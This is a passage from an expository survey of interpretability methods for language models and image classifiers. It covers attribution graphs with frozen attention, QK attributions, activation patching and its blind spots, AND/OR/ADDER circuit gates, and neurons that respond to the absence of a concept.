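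Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which the missing attention made their graphs "essentially useless". They chose their published case studies from prompts where attention was not the main thing to explain, so the success of those studies doesn't show how often the problem arises. The problem may also affect parts of the successful graphs. In one successful graph, where a model smaller than Haiku completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" has almost no effect on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by influencing where heads attend.

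### What the perturbation tests could detect

A graph describes the modified model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the original model responds to changes in the same way. They made the same change to the internal activations of both models and compared the effects in later layers.

One layer after the change, the effects in the original and modified models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4 (0 would mean identical effects). Agreement got much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalization is partly responsible, because the original model rescales its residual stream after a change and the modified model does not.

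These figures don't measure missing attention effects, because Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention weights in the original model too. They did the same in their case studies when they suppressed features to test a graph. If a feature in the original model worked by changing where an attention head attends, neither test could have detected that effect. They also note that with attention frozen, an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, so their case studies mainly test whether effects continue along longer paths.

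### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing QK circuit. Their method relies on the fact that an attention score, before softmax, is a product of the residual streams at two positions. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

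$$z_{ij} = x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^\top = \sum_{m,n} f_m f'_n\,\bigl(d_m W_{QK}\, d_n^{\prime\top}\bigr) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $f_m$ and $d_m$ are the activation and vector of a feature on the query side, at the position that is attending. The primed symbols are the same quantities for a feature on the key side, at the position that may receive attention. Each term is a *QK attribution*, and the terms add up to the score. A negative term means that the pair of features lowers the score, which reduces the head's attention to the key position.

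An analyst also needs to know which heads to examine. An edge in the original graph combines every route between two features, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this with *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to describe the residual stream at each layer as a sum of a few active features. The researchers draw edges only between neighboring layers, so each edge can pass through at most one attention layer. A head's *head loading* is the part of an edge that it carries.

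The revised graphs explain attention better, but their edges now pass through the original MLPs instead of a transcoder, so those edges are no longer exactly linear. They depend on a slope at the current input and may be less reliable when the input changes.

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the new method recovered both steps of induction. Early heads attend from a first name to the title before it, which lets them mark "Sally" as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", later heads give high attention scores to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" from the key-side input to these heads, without changing what the heads copied. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

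They had to change roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this result. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that other heads normally start attending to "Sally" when the first ones stop, which would be another form of self-repair.

For the multiple-choice question, they found heads that tend to attend to anything the model has marked as a correct answer, and do so more strongly when the model is about to answer such a question. They confirmed this by weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C. But the new graph still doesn't fully show how the model recognized 1945 as correct. The features responsible seem to combine the year with information from the question, and the transfer between positions is left in the error terms.

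### Yellow and red bananas

Kamath and colleagues' clearest example of a condition acting through attention comes from two prompts that differ in one word. They told Haiku to answer yes or no and asked whether the color of a banana is yellow. It answered "Yes", but when they changed "yellow" to "red", it answered "No".

The researchers expected the model to work out that bananas are yellow and then compare this with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it did. Instead, they traced each answer back to features on the word "banana", including some for bananas and several for nouns in general. These features differed somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite answers.

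The difference was in which attention heads carried the information:

| | Prompt with "yellow" | Prompt with "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Source | noun and banana features | similar noun and banana features |
| Heads that carry the information | "concordance" heads | "discordance" heads |
| First feature activated | plausible properties of things | discordant statements |
| Next feature activated | correct answer | false statements about equalities |
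| Answer | Yes | No |

QK attributions show why different heads were active. The heads attend from the color word (the query) to "banana" (the key). A yellow feature paired with a banana feature raises the score in the concordance heads and lowers it in the discordance heads. A red feature does the opposite.

Kamath and colleagues then tested this explanation on the "yellow" prompt. They strengthened one red feature and weakened one yellow feature, only in the query-side input to these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and Haiku's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The change did not require extreme settings.

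The model's behavior here resembles this program:

```
if matches(color, noun)
  then verdict = plausible(noun)
  else verdict = discordant(noun)
```

The color determines which operation copies information from the noun, while the noun does not contain the answer to the question. This closely fits Denning and Denning's definition of an implicit flow. Their example used the constant 0 as the arbitrary source, and here the source is the word "banana", which is the same in both prompts.

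An attribution graph with frozen attention would show a path from "banana" to "Yes" in one case and from "banana" to "No" in the other. An analyst comparing the graphs could tell that something else had changed, but neither graph has an edge from the color to the heads' attention. Kamath and colleagues' experiment provides that connection by changing the color only in the computation of where the heads attend, while leaving the information they copy from "banana" unchanged.

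The parallel isn't exact, because the model runs both sets of heads on both prompts and attention weights can take intermediate values. These heads also write their output at the color word, so later layers can read the color there directly. The experiment shows that changing the queries is enough to reverse the answer, but the color may have other effects.

The mechanism may be more general, since the same heads also distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", this time using features for numbers separated by 5. Scaling up the output of one concordance or discordance head could also reverse an answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" took a larger change than the reverse, and Kamath and colleagues suggest that the model accepts a statement only if several checks succeed but can reject it after one failure. They describe their conclusions about these heads as preliminary.

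### A score does not determine a weight

QK attributions explain the score for one position, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the others. Suppose one pair of features adds 5 to the score of each of three positions, and another pair adds 2 to the first position only. The scores are 7, 5 and 5, and the first position gets 79% of the attention. A list of QK attributions for that position puts the 5 at the top. But removing the 5 from all three positions doesn't change the attention weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Removing the 2 reduces the first position's weight to 33%.

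Competition for attention can also act as a condition. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) points out that a head could attend to A if A is present and to B otherwise, just by giving A a higher score. If A scores 10, B scores 5 and a third position scores 0, B gets 0.7% of the attention. If we replace A with something that scores 0, B gets 98.7%. B's score and its QK attributions are the same in both cases, so the analyst can explain the change only by looking at A.

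Kamath and colleagues calculate attributions for every position, so the information about A is available, but they have no automatic way to pick out the competing positions that matter. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they had studied only one pair of positions at a time, so they could not see any logic based on competition. They did not know how often heads use it.

The number of pairs is another obstacle. With 100 active features at each of two positions, a single attention score is a sum of 10,000 terms, one for each pair of features, and a model computes a separate score for every head and every pair of positions. Analysts read only the largest terms.

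Even when the largest terms are easy to interpret, they may not show exactly when a condition holds. One head in Haiku attends between the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The QK attributions pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the last three digits, so the head seems to respond to any year from 1000 to 1999. Luger and colleagues tried different years and found that it attends strongly only up to 1986.

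Another head tends to attend between places that don't belong together. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the unrelated word "a", with a weight of 0.87. QK attributions showed that the head was responding to a Zambian feature at "a", which an earlier head had copied there from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The condition therefore depended on information that the earlier head had moved.

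Luger and colleagues also re-examined a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. They found that the head has a broader role: it copies whatever the model has marked as relevant in several kinds of text, including dialogue. They could not describe this role precisely enough to test it across all their examples. They also write that no one yet knows how to replace an attention layer with simple features, as a transcoder does for an MLP.

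### Training a model to attend to fewer positions

The problem of too many pairs is easier if most attention weights are exactly zero. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave each pair of positions in each head an on-off gate that multiplies the ordinary attention weight and opens with a probability determined by the query and key. They then continued training GPT-2 and OLMo-7B to use as few open gates as possible while predicting text almost as well as before.

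GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its possible connections between positions, and OLMo 0.44%. Prediction loss rose only slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo.

Draye and colleagues built ten attribution graphs for GPT-2 and counted the attention heads and key-query pairs needed to account for 90% of an average edge. A sparse version of the model needed 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original. Analyzing a graph took minutes instead of hours because a closed gate contributes nothing.

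When the sparse model completes "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small", five heads carry 80% of the connection from "large" to the answer, compared with more than 40 in the original model. Features for "opposite" and "large" influence the keys, and features for text in quotation marks or brackets influence the queries. Because so few heads are involved, an analyst can trace what makes each one attend.

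However, these explanations apply to the retrained model. Similar predictions don't guarantee that the original model used the same mechanism, and the large reduction in connections suggests that at least some of the computation changed. Draye and colleagues could not repeat the attribution-graph experiment on OLMo because training transcoders for it would have taken too much computation.

### Finding what makes a head attend

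Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, take a more direct approach. They look for the information in the residual stream that causes a head to attend to a particular position. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, improve the method, which now has four steps for each head and pair of positions:

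1. Split the residual stream into the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs.
2. Split each output further, along the directions that the head's QK circuit uses.
3. Estimate with integrated gradients how much each piece adds to the attention weight.
4. Remove the pieces in order of importance, recalculating the weight each time, until it falls below a chosen threshold.

The removed pieces are the ones that kept the gate open. The method recalculates the whole softmax, so it accounts for competing positions. A query-side piece that raises every score equally gets no credit, unlike the pair that added 5 in the earlier example.

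Repeating these steps backward from the answer produces a circuit for one prompt. The method needs only one run of the original model and no transcoder. On the task of naming the person who receives an object, Gemma-2 2B's circuits averaged 215 edges, compared with 7,086 under the earlier version, which used a linear approximation to attention.

Franco and colleagues also asked a language model to describe what each piece represented. The descriptions fitted the relevant examples better than random ones for 63% of the pieces in GPT-2 but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. This is a fairly weak test, since a vague description can pass it.

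The circuits showed that one head in GPT-2 finds the recipient's name in different ways. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, which causes the later head to attend to her name. When the recipient is named first, the later head uses more general clues about sentence structure. If attention were frozen, both cases would look like the same head copying a name.

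The method explains why a head attends, which the original attribution graphs do not. But if the relevant information came from an MLP, then unlike those graphs, the method does not trace what made the MLP produce it. The threshold in the last step is also a rule of thumb.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead looks for parts of the query-key space that represent recognizable properties. A head gives a high score when the query and key match within one of these parts. The method found parts for categories of meaning and for *binding*, which is information about which items in a text belong together. It can divide an attention score among the parts it has found.

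### Crediting queries and keys in a single graph

An attribution method can also hold the attention weights fixed and still give credit to whatever produced them. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) proposes UNPACK, which traces credit for an answer backward through the model. At each attention head, it gives one-third of the credit to the components that shaped the query, one-third to those that shaped the key, and one-third to those that supplied the value.

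Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK on the same name-completion task in GPT-2, where other researchers had already mapped the circuit with path patching. In that circuit, one group of heads changes the queries of a second group so that the second group doesn't copy the repeated name. UNPACK ranked the first group as the strongest influence on those queries and found it in every case. For the keys, the same group ranked only tenth and appeared in 48% of cases. A score for each head as a whole would not show this difference between queries and keys.

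But the equal split is only a convention. If a head attended to the same position on every prompt, two-thirds of its credit would still go to the query and key. UNPACK also divides credit according to contributions to the attention score, so it can give credit to a contribution that softmax cancels out.

Chen and colleagues observed a related problem, in which first-layer components got high credit whether or not the prompt contained a repeated name. They could separate these from the task-specific components only by comparing the results with those for similar prompts without the repetition. They describe UNPACK as measuring how much a component contributed to the computation that took place, which can differ from the effect of changing that component.

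### Where frozen attention is still in use

Many researchers still freeze attention, and for some questions this loses little. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied how Qwen 3 models choose between "a" and "an" before a noun they have not yet produced. The 14-billion-parameter model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", the article that "accountant" requires.

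Their graph has features for "accountant" at the last word of the prompt, with edges to features that promote "an". The condition that determines the article is therefore already present where the model chooses it, so the graph can show the condition without explaining any attention weights. Interventions supported this account. Removing the "accountant" features and others like them made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in cases where a model had wrongly chosen "a" made "an" more likely. The graph would be less useful for explaining why attention heads brought information about financial records to that position.

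Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, apply the same approach to models that generate images, and state that their graphs do not explain why the model attends where it does. The graphs still helped them correct mistakes, such as a red stop sign when the prompt asked for a white one. Suppressing a feature for red produced the requested color in 56% of images across eight prompts. Also suppressing three features chosen from the red feature's graph raised this to 82%. Choosing the three by how often they were active with the red feature instead gave 77%, which was not significantly different. However, that method destroyed the object in 22% of images, compared with 14% when the features were chosen from the graph.

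## Can an analysis see a condition that did not fire, or that was met twice?

An attribution method can miss a condition even if it freezes nothing. A condition can affect the output by not being met, if meeting it would have turned on something that changed the output. Two conditions may also both be met when either would have been enough, so removing one does not change the output.

### Features that other features keep off

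If a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answers "Basketball". If the user asks about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it apologizes and says that it cannot find a record of him. Researchers at Anthropic traced the difference to a group of "can't answer" features. These are active by default when a user asks something, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. Features for people and topics that the model knows about suppress them. Haiku's behavior resembles this program:

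```
answer = recall(name)
decline = 1
if (known(name)) decline = 0
if (decline) answer = "I can't find a record"
```

For Jordan, the program sets `decline` to 0 and skips the last assignment. A tracker that marks whatever the program writes under a condition would mark `decline` but not `answer`, as with the two-test program in the second section.

An attribution graph has a similar gap. Haiku gives Jordan's sport because the "can't answer" features are off, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs cannot explain this by default, since they contain only active features. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and the following inputs:

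| | Batkin | Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Default input | 3 | 3 |
| Input from a "known name" feature | 0 | −4 |
| Total | 3 | −1 |
| Activation | 3 | 0 |

The graph for Batkin has an edge from the feature to the apology, but the feature is missing from the graph for Jordan, so there is no node to which the −4 can be assigned. A gradient does not help either, because every score that passes through the feature is zero, as with the shut ReLU switch.

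An analyst who suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph, but it is hard to know which of the millions to add. Ameisen and colleagues paired prompts about known and unknown names and examined the features active in at least one prompt of each pair. The "can't answer" features were active for the unknown name, Batkin, and weaker or inactive for the known name, Jordan.

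Interventions partly confirmed the explanation. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport. But strengthening the features for unfamiliar names did not make it decline to answer about Jordan. The interventions that worked also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

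The same circuit may explain some false answers. Haiku credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write. Its "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made it decline to answer. Haiku may have recognized the name without having learned about any of his papers. To explain this mistake, an analyst has to show why Haiku did not refuse.

Comparing prompts requires a guess about which difference matters. Ameisen and colleagues suggest removing features to find inactive ones that are only "one ablation away" from turning on, which might avoid that guess. In the example, removing the "known name" feature raises the total from −1 to 3, which turns the "can't answer" feature on. But if two such features each contributed −4, the total would be −5, and removing one would raise it only to −1, so the search would find nothing.

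Studying the transcoder's weights directly, without choosing a prompt, has a different problem, because many of the weights connect unrelated features. Keeping only the weights between features that are often active together would filter these out, but it would also discard the weights through which one feature reliably suppresses another, since those two features are rarely active at the same time.

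A graph can show suppression as a negative edge if it includes the suppressed feature. Mazur and colleagues found such edges in their graphs of an image generator, where some features suppressed a competing concept. Replacing one concept with the other required changing both the features for the concept that was present and the features suppressing the alternative.

### Neurons that respond to missing concepts

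A network can also use the absence of something from its input. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies this in image classifiers. It defines a neuron as *encoding the absence* of a concept in a given input if adding the concept to that input would lower the neuron's activation.

A neuron that responds to the absence of a concept needs a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept, and a positive input that turns it on when the concept is missing. The positive input can come from another concept, an average over the previous layer or a constant. If it comes from another concept, the neuron responds when that concept is present and the first is absent.

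Hesse and colleagues' simplest test imitates a motion detector in the fly's visual system. Their hand-built network measures rightward motion $r$ and leftward motion $l$, and one of its outputs is $r - l$. Gradient times input gives these scores:

| Input | Output | Score for r | Score for l |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightward motion only (r = 1, l = 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both directions (r = 1, l = 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

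In the top row, leftward motion gets a score of zero, although the output is high partly because there is no leftward motion. The score is zero because the method multiplies the slope with respect to $l$ by $l$ itself, which is zero. The slope is −1 in both rows, so freezing and saturation don't explain the score.

Integrated gradients has the same problem when it starts from zero. When Hesse and colleagues applied it to a sequence moving right, it highlighted only the rightward motion. Starting from an input with leftward motion ($r = 0$ and $l = 1$) would have helped, because the output then rises from −1 to 1, and the method assigns 1 to the appearance of rightward motion and 1 to the disappearance of leftward motion.

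Hesse and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, *non-target attribution*, computes the scores for one class on images from other classes. Those images are more likely to contain the concept whose absence matters, and the concept then gets a negative score, as $l$ does in the bottom row. The second adapts feature visualization, which is normally used to find images that maximize a neuron's activation. Hesse and colleagues instead find images that minimize its value before the activation function, because these show what suppresses the neuron.

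### Absence in trained image classifiers

To look for encoded absences in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Hesse and colleagues chose the 100 images that most strongly activated each channel (a group of neurons that apply the same weights across the image) or neuron in the last layer before the classifier. They then pasted a small patch from another image into a corner of each one. The table shows the average activation for three networks:

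| Network | No patch | Random patch | Strongly activating patch | Strongly suppressing patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

The suppressing patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. These counts are not very surprising, because Hesse and colleagues had searched for the patches with the lowest activations. The patches' contents are more informative. For example, a ResNet-50 channel that helps recognize border collies responded negatively to parts of Leonbergers, another breed of dog. One use of encoded absences seems to be ruling out similar classes.

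Hesse and colleagues also tested whether suppression changes the network's classifications. They took images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, found the most important channel for each, and pasted in eight patches that suppress that channel. The classification changed for 84% of images, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing part of another dog can also change the classification by adding evidence for that dog's breed. When they prevented every neuron's activation from rising, so that the patches could only suppress, the classification changed for 8.2% of images, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Suppression alone has a measurable effect, but it accounts for only a small part of the 84%. The effect might be larger with patches chosen to suppress several channels.

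Ignoring absence can also leave a bias in a model. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on images of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colorful patch beside it and no malignant lesion did. The usual correction penalizes the classifier for giving the patch credit when it predicts "benign". But the classifier can still use a rule like this one:

```
malignant = 1
if (patch) malignant = 0
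```

When there is no patch, the assignment inside the branch does not run, so the patch influences the result through a hidden implicit flow. Hesse and colleagues added a second penalty, for the negative score that the patch gives the "malignant" output on benign images. These are the shares of test images that each classifier got right:

| Correction | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch |
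|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 99% | 0% |
| Presence only | 66% | 88% | 17% |
| Presence and absence | 74% | 88% | 43% |

On images without patches, the classifier with both corrections averaged 81%, the same as one trained without the bias. Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method removes the bias, but adding a patch still reduces accuracy on malignant lesions from 88% to 43% (last column), so some of the bias remains.

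### Changing one input at a time

Patching avoids the problems with slopes, but patching one activation at a time can still miss conditions, and which ones it misses depends on the direction of the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions. *Noising* puts an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to see what breaks the answer. *Denoising* puts an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to see what restores the answer.

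Let A and B be two conditions that are both met in the clean run and both unmet in the corrupted run. An AND gate needs both of them, and an OR gate needs at least one:

| Run | A | B | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise A, or denoise B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise B, or denoise A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising A and denoising B put the gate in the same state, but they give different results because the experimenter compares noising with the top row and denoising with the bottom row. Noising either input turns off an AND gate but not an OR gate, so it misses both inputs to the OR gate. Denoising either input turns on an OR gate but not an AND gate, so it misses both inputs to the AND gate.

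A gate multiplied by a value behaves like a logical AND, since the output is zero if either factor is zero. If both factors are zero in the corrupted run, restoring only one leaves the output at zero. Attention self-repair, by contrast, behaves like a logical OR.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects the combination promotes "Prize". The corrupted prompt is random words. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words, because the answer depends on all of them. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel" but not "Peace", while the neuron's clean activation already reflects both.

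Real backups are usually incomplete, which makes them easier to detect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components made up for about 70% of the effect of removing one. Noising would still show the remaining 30%, so it would underestimate the component's importance but not miss it.

The backups are harder to find. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) relates them to what philosophers call *preemption*, where one cause acts and another would have acted in its place. Removing a backup that has not yet taken over has little or no visible effect, so the experimenter first has to remove the component it backs up.

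### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use noising and denoising together to classify the connections in a model. They add a third type of gate, the *ADDER*, whose inputs contribute independently. Both methods find all of an ADDER's inputs, because changing any one of them always changes the sum.

They also derive which connections a circuit must contain. A circuit is *faithful* if it reproduces the model's behavior on its own, and *complete* if removing it from the model destroys the behavior. The smallest faithful circuit contains every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate, since one is enough to keep an OR gate on. A faithful circuit can therefore omit a backup route. The smallest complete circuit contains every input to the OR and ADDER gates but only one input to each AND gate,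 since removing one is enough to turn an AND gate off.

A search can make an arbitrary choice about which input to an OR gate to keep. Some methods test connections one at a time and permanently remove any that seem unnecessary. When inputs A and B are both on, a method that tests A first removes it because B keeps the gate on, and then has to keep B. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead.

Gradient methods may find neither input. Chen and colleagues build the gates from ReLUs, with $x = A + B$:

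$$\text{AND} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1), \qquad \text{OR} = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

In the clean run, $x = 2$, so the AND gate has slope 1 and the OR gate has slope 0. In the corrupted run, $x = 0$, and the AND gate has slope 0 while the OR gate has slope 1. A gradient therefore misses the inputs to a saturated gate, but the same gate can have a nonzero slope in the other run.

Chen and colleagues' method searches once with noising and once with denoising. It labels a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. The conference version of the paper, by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, gives examples of how much gates of each type affect the predictions of GPT-2 on the name-completion task. The numbers are KL divergences, which measure the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities:

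| Inputs kept | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| First only | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Second only | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three patterns are very clear, but they partly follow from how Chen and colleagues chose the labels. They label a connection AND when breaking it alone has an effect and restoring it alone does not, so a gate with this label should lose its effect when one input is gone.

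Better evidence comes from comparing the gates with other researchers' findings about the same circuit. Inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needed one head that detects repeated words and another that looks at the previous word. Inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, as we would expect of backups.

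ADDER gates had the largest effect on the output, while AND and OR gates had similar, smaller effects. The share of each type depended on the search method. A method that keeps every connection above a threshold found nearly equal numbers of all three, while one that learns which connections to keep found mostly ADDER connections. These shares are therefore weak evidence of how common each type is in the model. The labels also depend on the relative sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will include ADDER connections that the denoising circuit leaves out, and the method will mislabel them as AND. Chen and colleagues reduce this error by making the circuits about the same size.

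Combining the two searches finds connections that noising misses. With edge attribution patching and circuits of 1,000 connections, GPT-2 got 39% of the name-completion prompts right without the noising circuit, 29% without the denoising circuit and 26% without the combined one, so most of the improvement came from denoising. Denoising circuits were less faithful than noising circuits, but combined circuits were about as faithful.

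### Conditions that both directions miss

The method at most doubles the computation because it still tests each connection by itself. This is not enough for every arrangement of gates. Consider

$$(A \text{ AND } B) \text{ OR } (C \text{ AND } D)$$

with all four conditions met in the clean run and none in the corrupted run. Noising A has no effect because C and D keep the output on. Denoising A has no effect because B is still missing. The same is true of the other three, so neither direction finds any of them. Two attention heads could form this pattern if they back each other up and each has to both attend to the right word and copy the right information. Chen and colleagues avoid such cases in their analysis by assuming that each gate feeds the output directly.

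They also acknowledge that their labels do not cover XOR, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Changing either input alone always changes the result, so both noising and denoising find that input, and the method labels XOR as ADDER. But changing both inputs together leaves the result unchanged. Equality tests have the same property, and they are the conditions that Bao and colleagues, and Hough and Bell, chose to track in programs.

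Testing pairs can distinguish all of these cases. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) measures the interaction between two components as

$$\mathrm{xINT}(A, B) = Y(\{A\}) + Y(\{B\}) - Y(\{A, B\}) - Y(\emptyset)$$

where $Y$ is the output after removing the components in brackets. For simple gates with two inputs that are both on, this gives:

| Gate | Nothing removed | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Interaction |
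|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A positive interaction can mean that two components overlap, so each matters more once the other is removed. The measure showed such an overlap in GPT-2 on sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should choose a later year. The third MLP partly compensated for both the second and the fourth.

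### The cost of testing combinations

The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Testing every combination of $N$ components takes about $2^N$ experiments, so exhaustive tests are practical only for very small groups. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), a study of a biological model, needed seven experiments for each group of three features and tested only eight groups.

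One way to reduce the work is to remove the components already known to matter and then test the rest. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this to find backup heads. Removing the three main heads in the name-completion circuit reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, because the backups took over. Removing all 11 main and backup heads together reduced it by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 total from removing each head separately. A random group of the same size showed no such difference.

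Not every circuit seems to have a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models use to represent whether something is alive, then repeated the search and found almost nothing that could do the same job. This makes a small backup circuit unlikely, but the search could have missed one spread over many connections.

How often alternatives exist may also depend on the question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative sets of neurons that could explain an answer were common when the model's confidence in the answer was low and less common when it was high.

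Even with unlimited computation, an analyst would not want a list of every condition that could have mattered. Haiku's answer about Jordan also depends on the user not having asked for a reply in French, and on countless other things that did not happen. Listing them all would be another form of over-tainting. Most of Haiku's features are inactive on any given prompt, and many would change the answer if they were active.

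### What a comparison takes for granted

Patching between two contrasting prompts can only find conditions that differ between the two runs. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching can find the components that distinguish the two people. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it will not find a component that only detects political leaders, or one that only detects that the answer should be a country, because those conditions are the same in both prompts.

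The choice of prompts determines which conditions patching can reveal. Suppose the clean prompt in the name-completion task introduces "John and Mary" with John as the giver, and the corrupted prompt introduces "Mary and John" with Mary as the giver. The recipient changes from Mary to John but is still the second person named. Patching reveals where the model represents the recipient's name, but not how it represents the recipient's position. Replacing the repeated name with a third one reveals components that detect the repetition. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts when looking for a circuit. To confirm the circuit, they recommend using prompts that vary everything it is supposed to depend on, then noising everything outside it to check that the behavior persists.

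Non-target attribution also depends on the choice of inputs, since at least some of them must contain the missing concept. Running it on every image for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take too much computation. Hesse and colleagues instead used the images that most suppressed a channel to choose where to apply the method. This gave an average negative score of 178, compared with 112 for random images. The score for random images is high partly because the method is noisy and partly because those images may also contain suppressing concepts.

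For Michael Jordan, the useful comparison was with someone the model did not know. Comparing him with a famous tennis player might have revealed the features that distinguish basketball from tennis, but it would probably have missed the "can't answer" features because they would have been off for both athletes.
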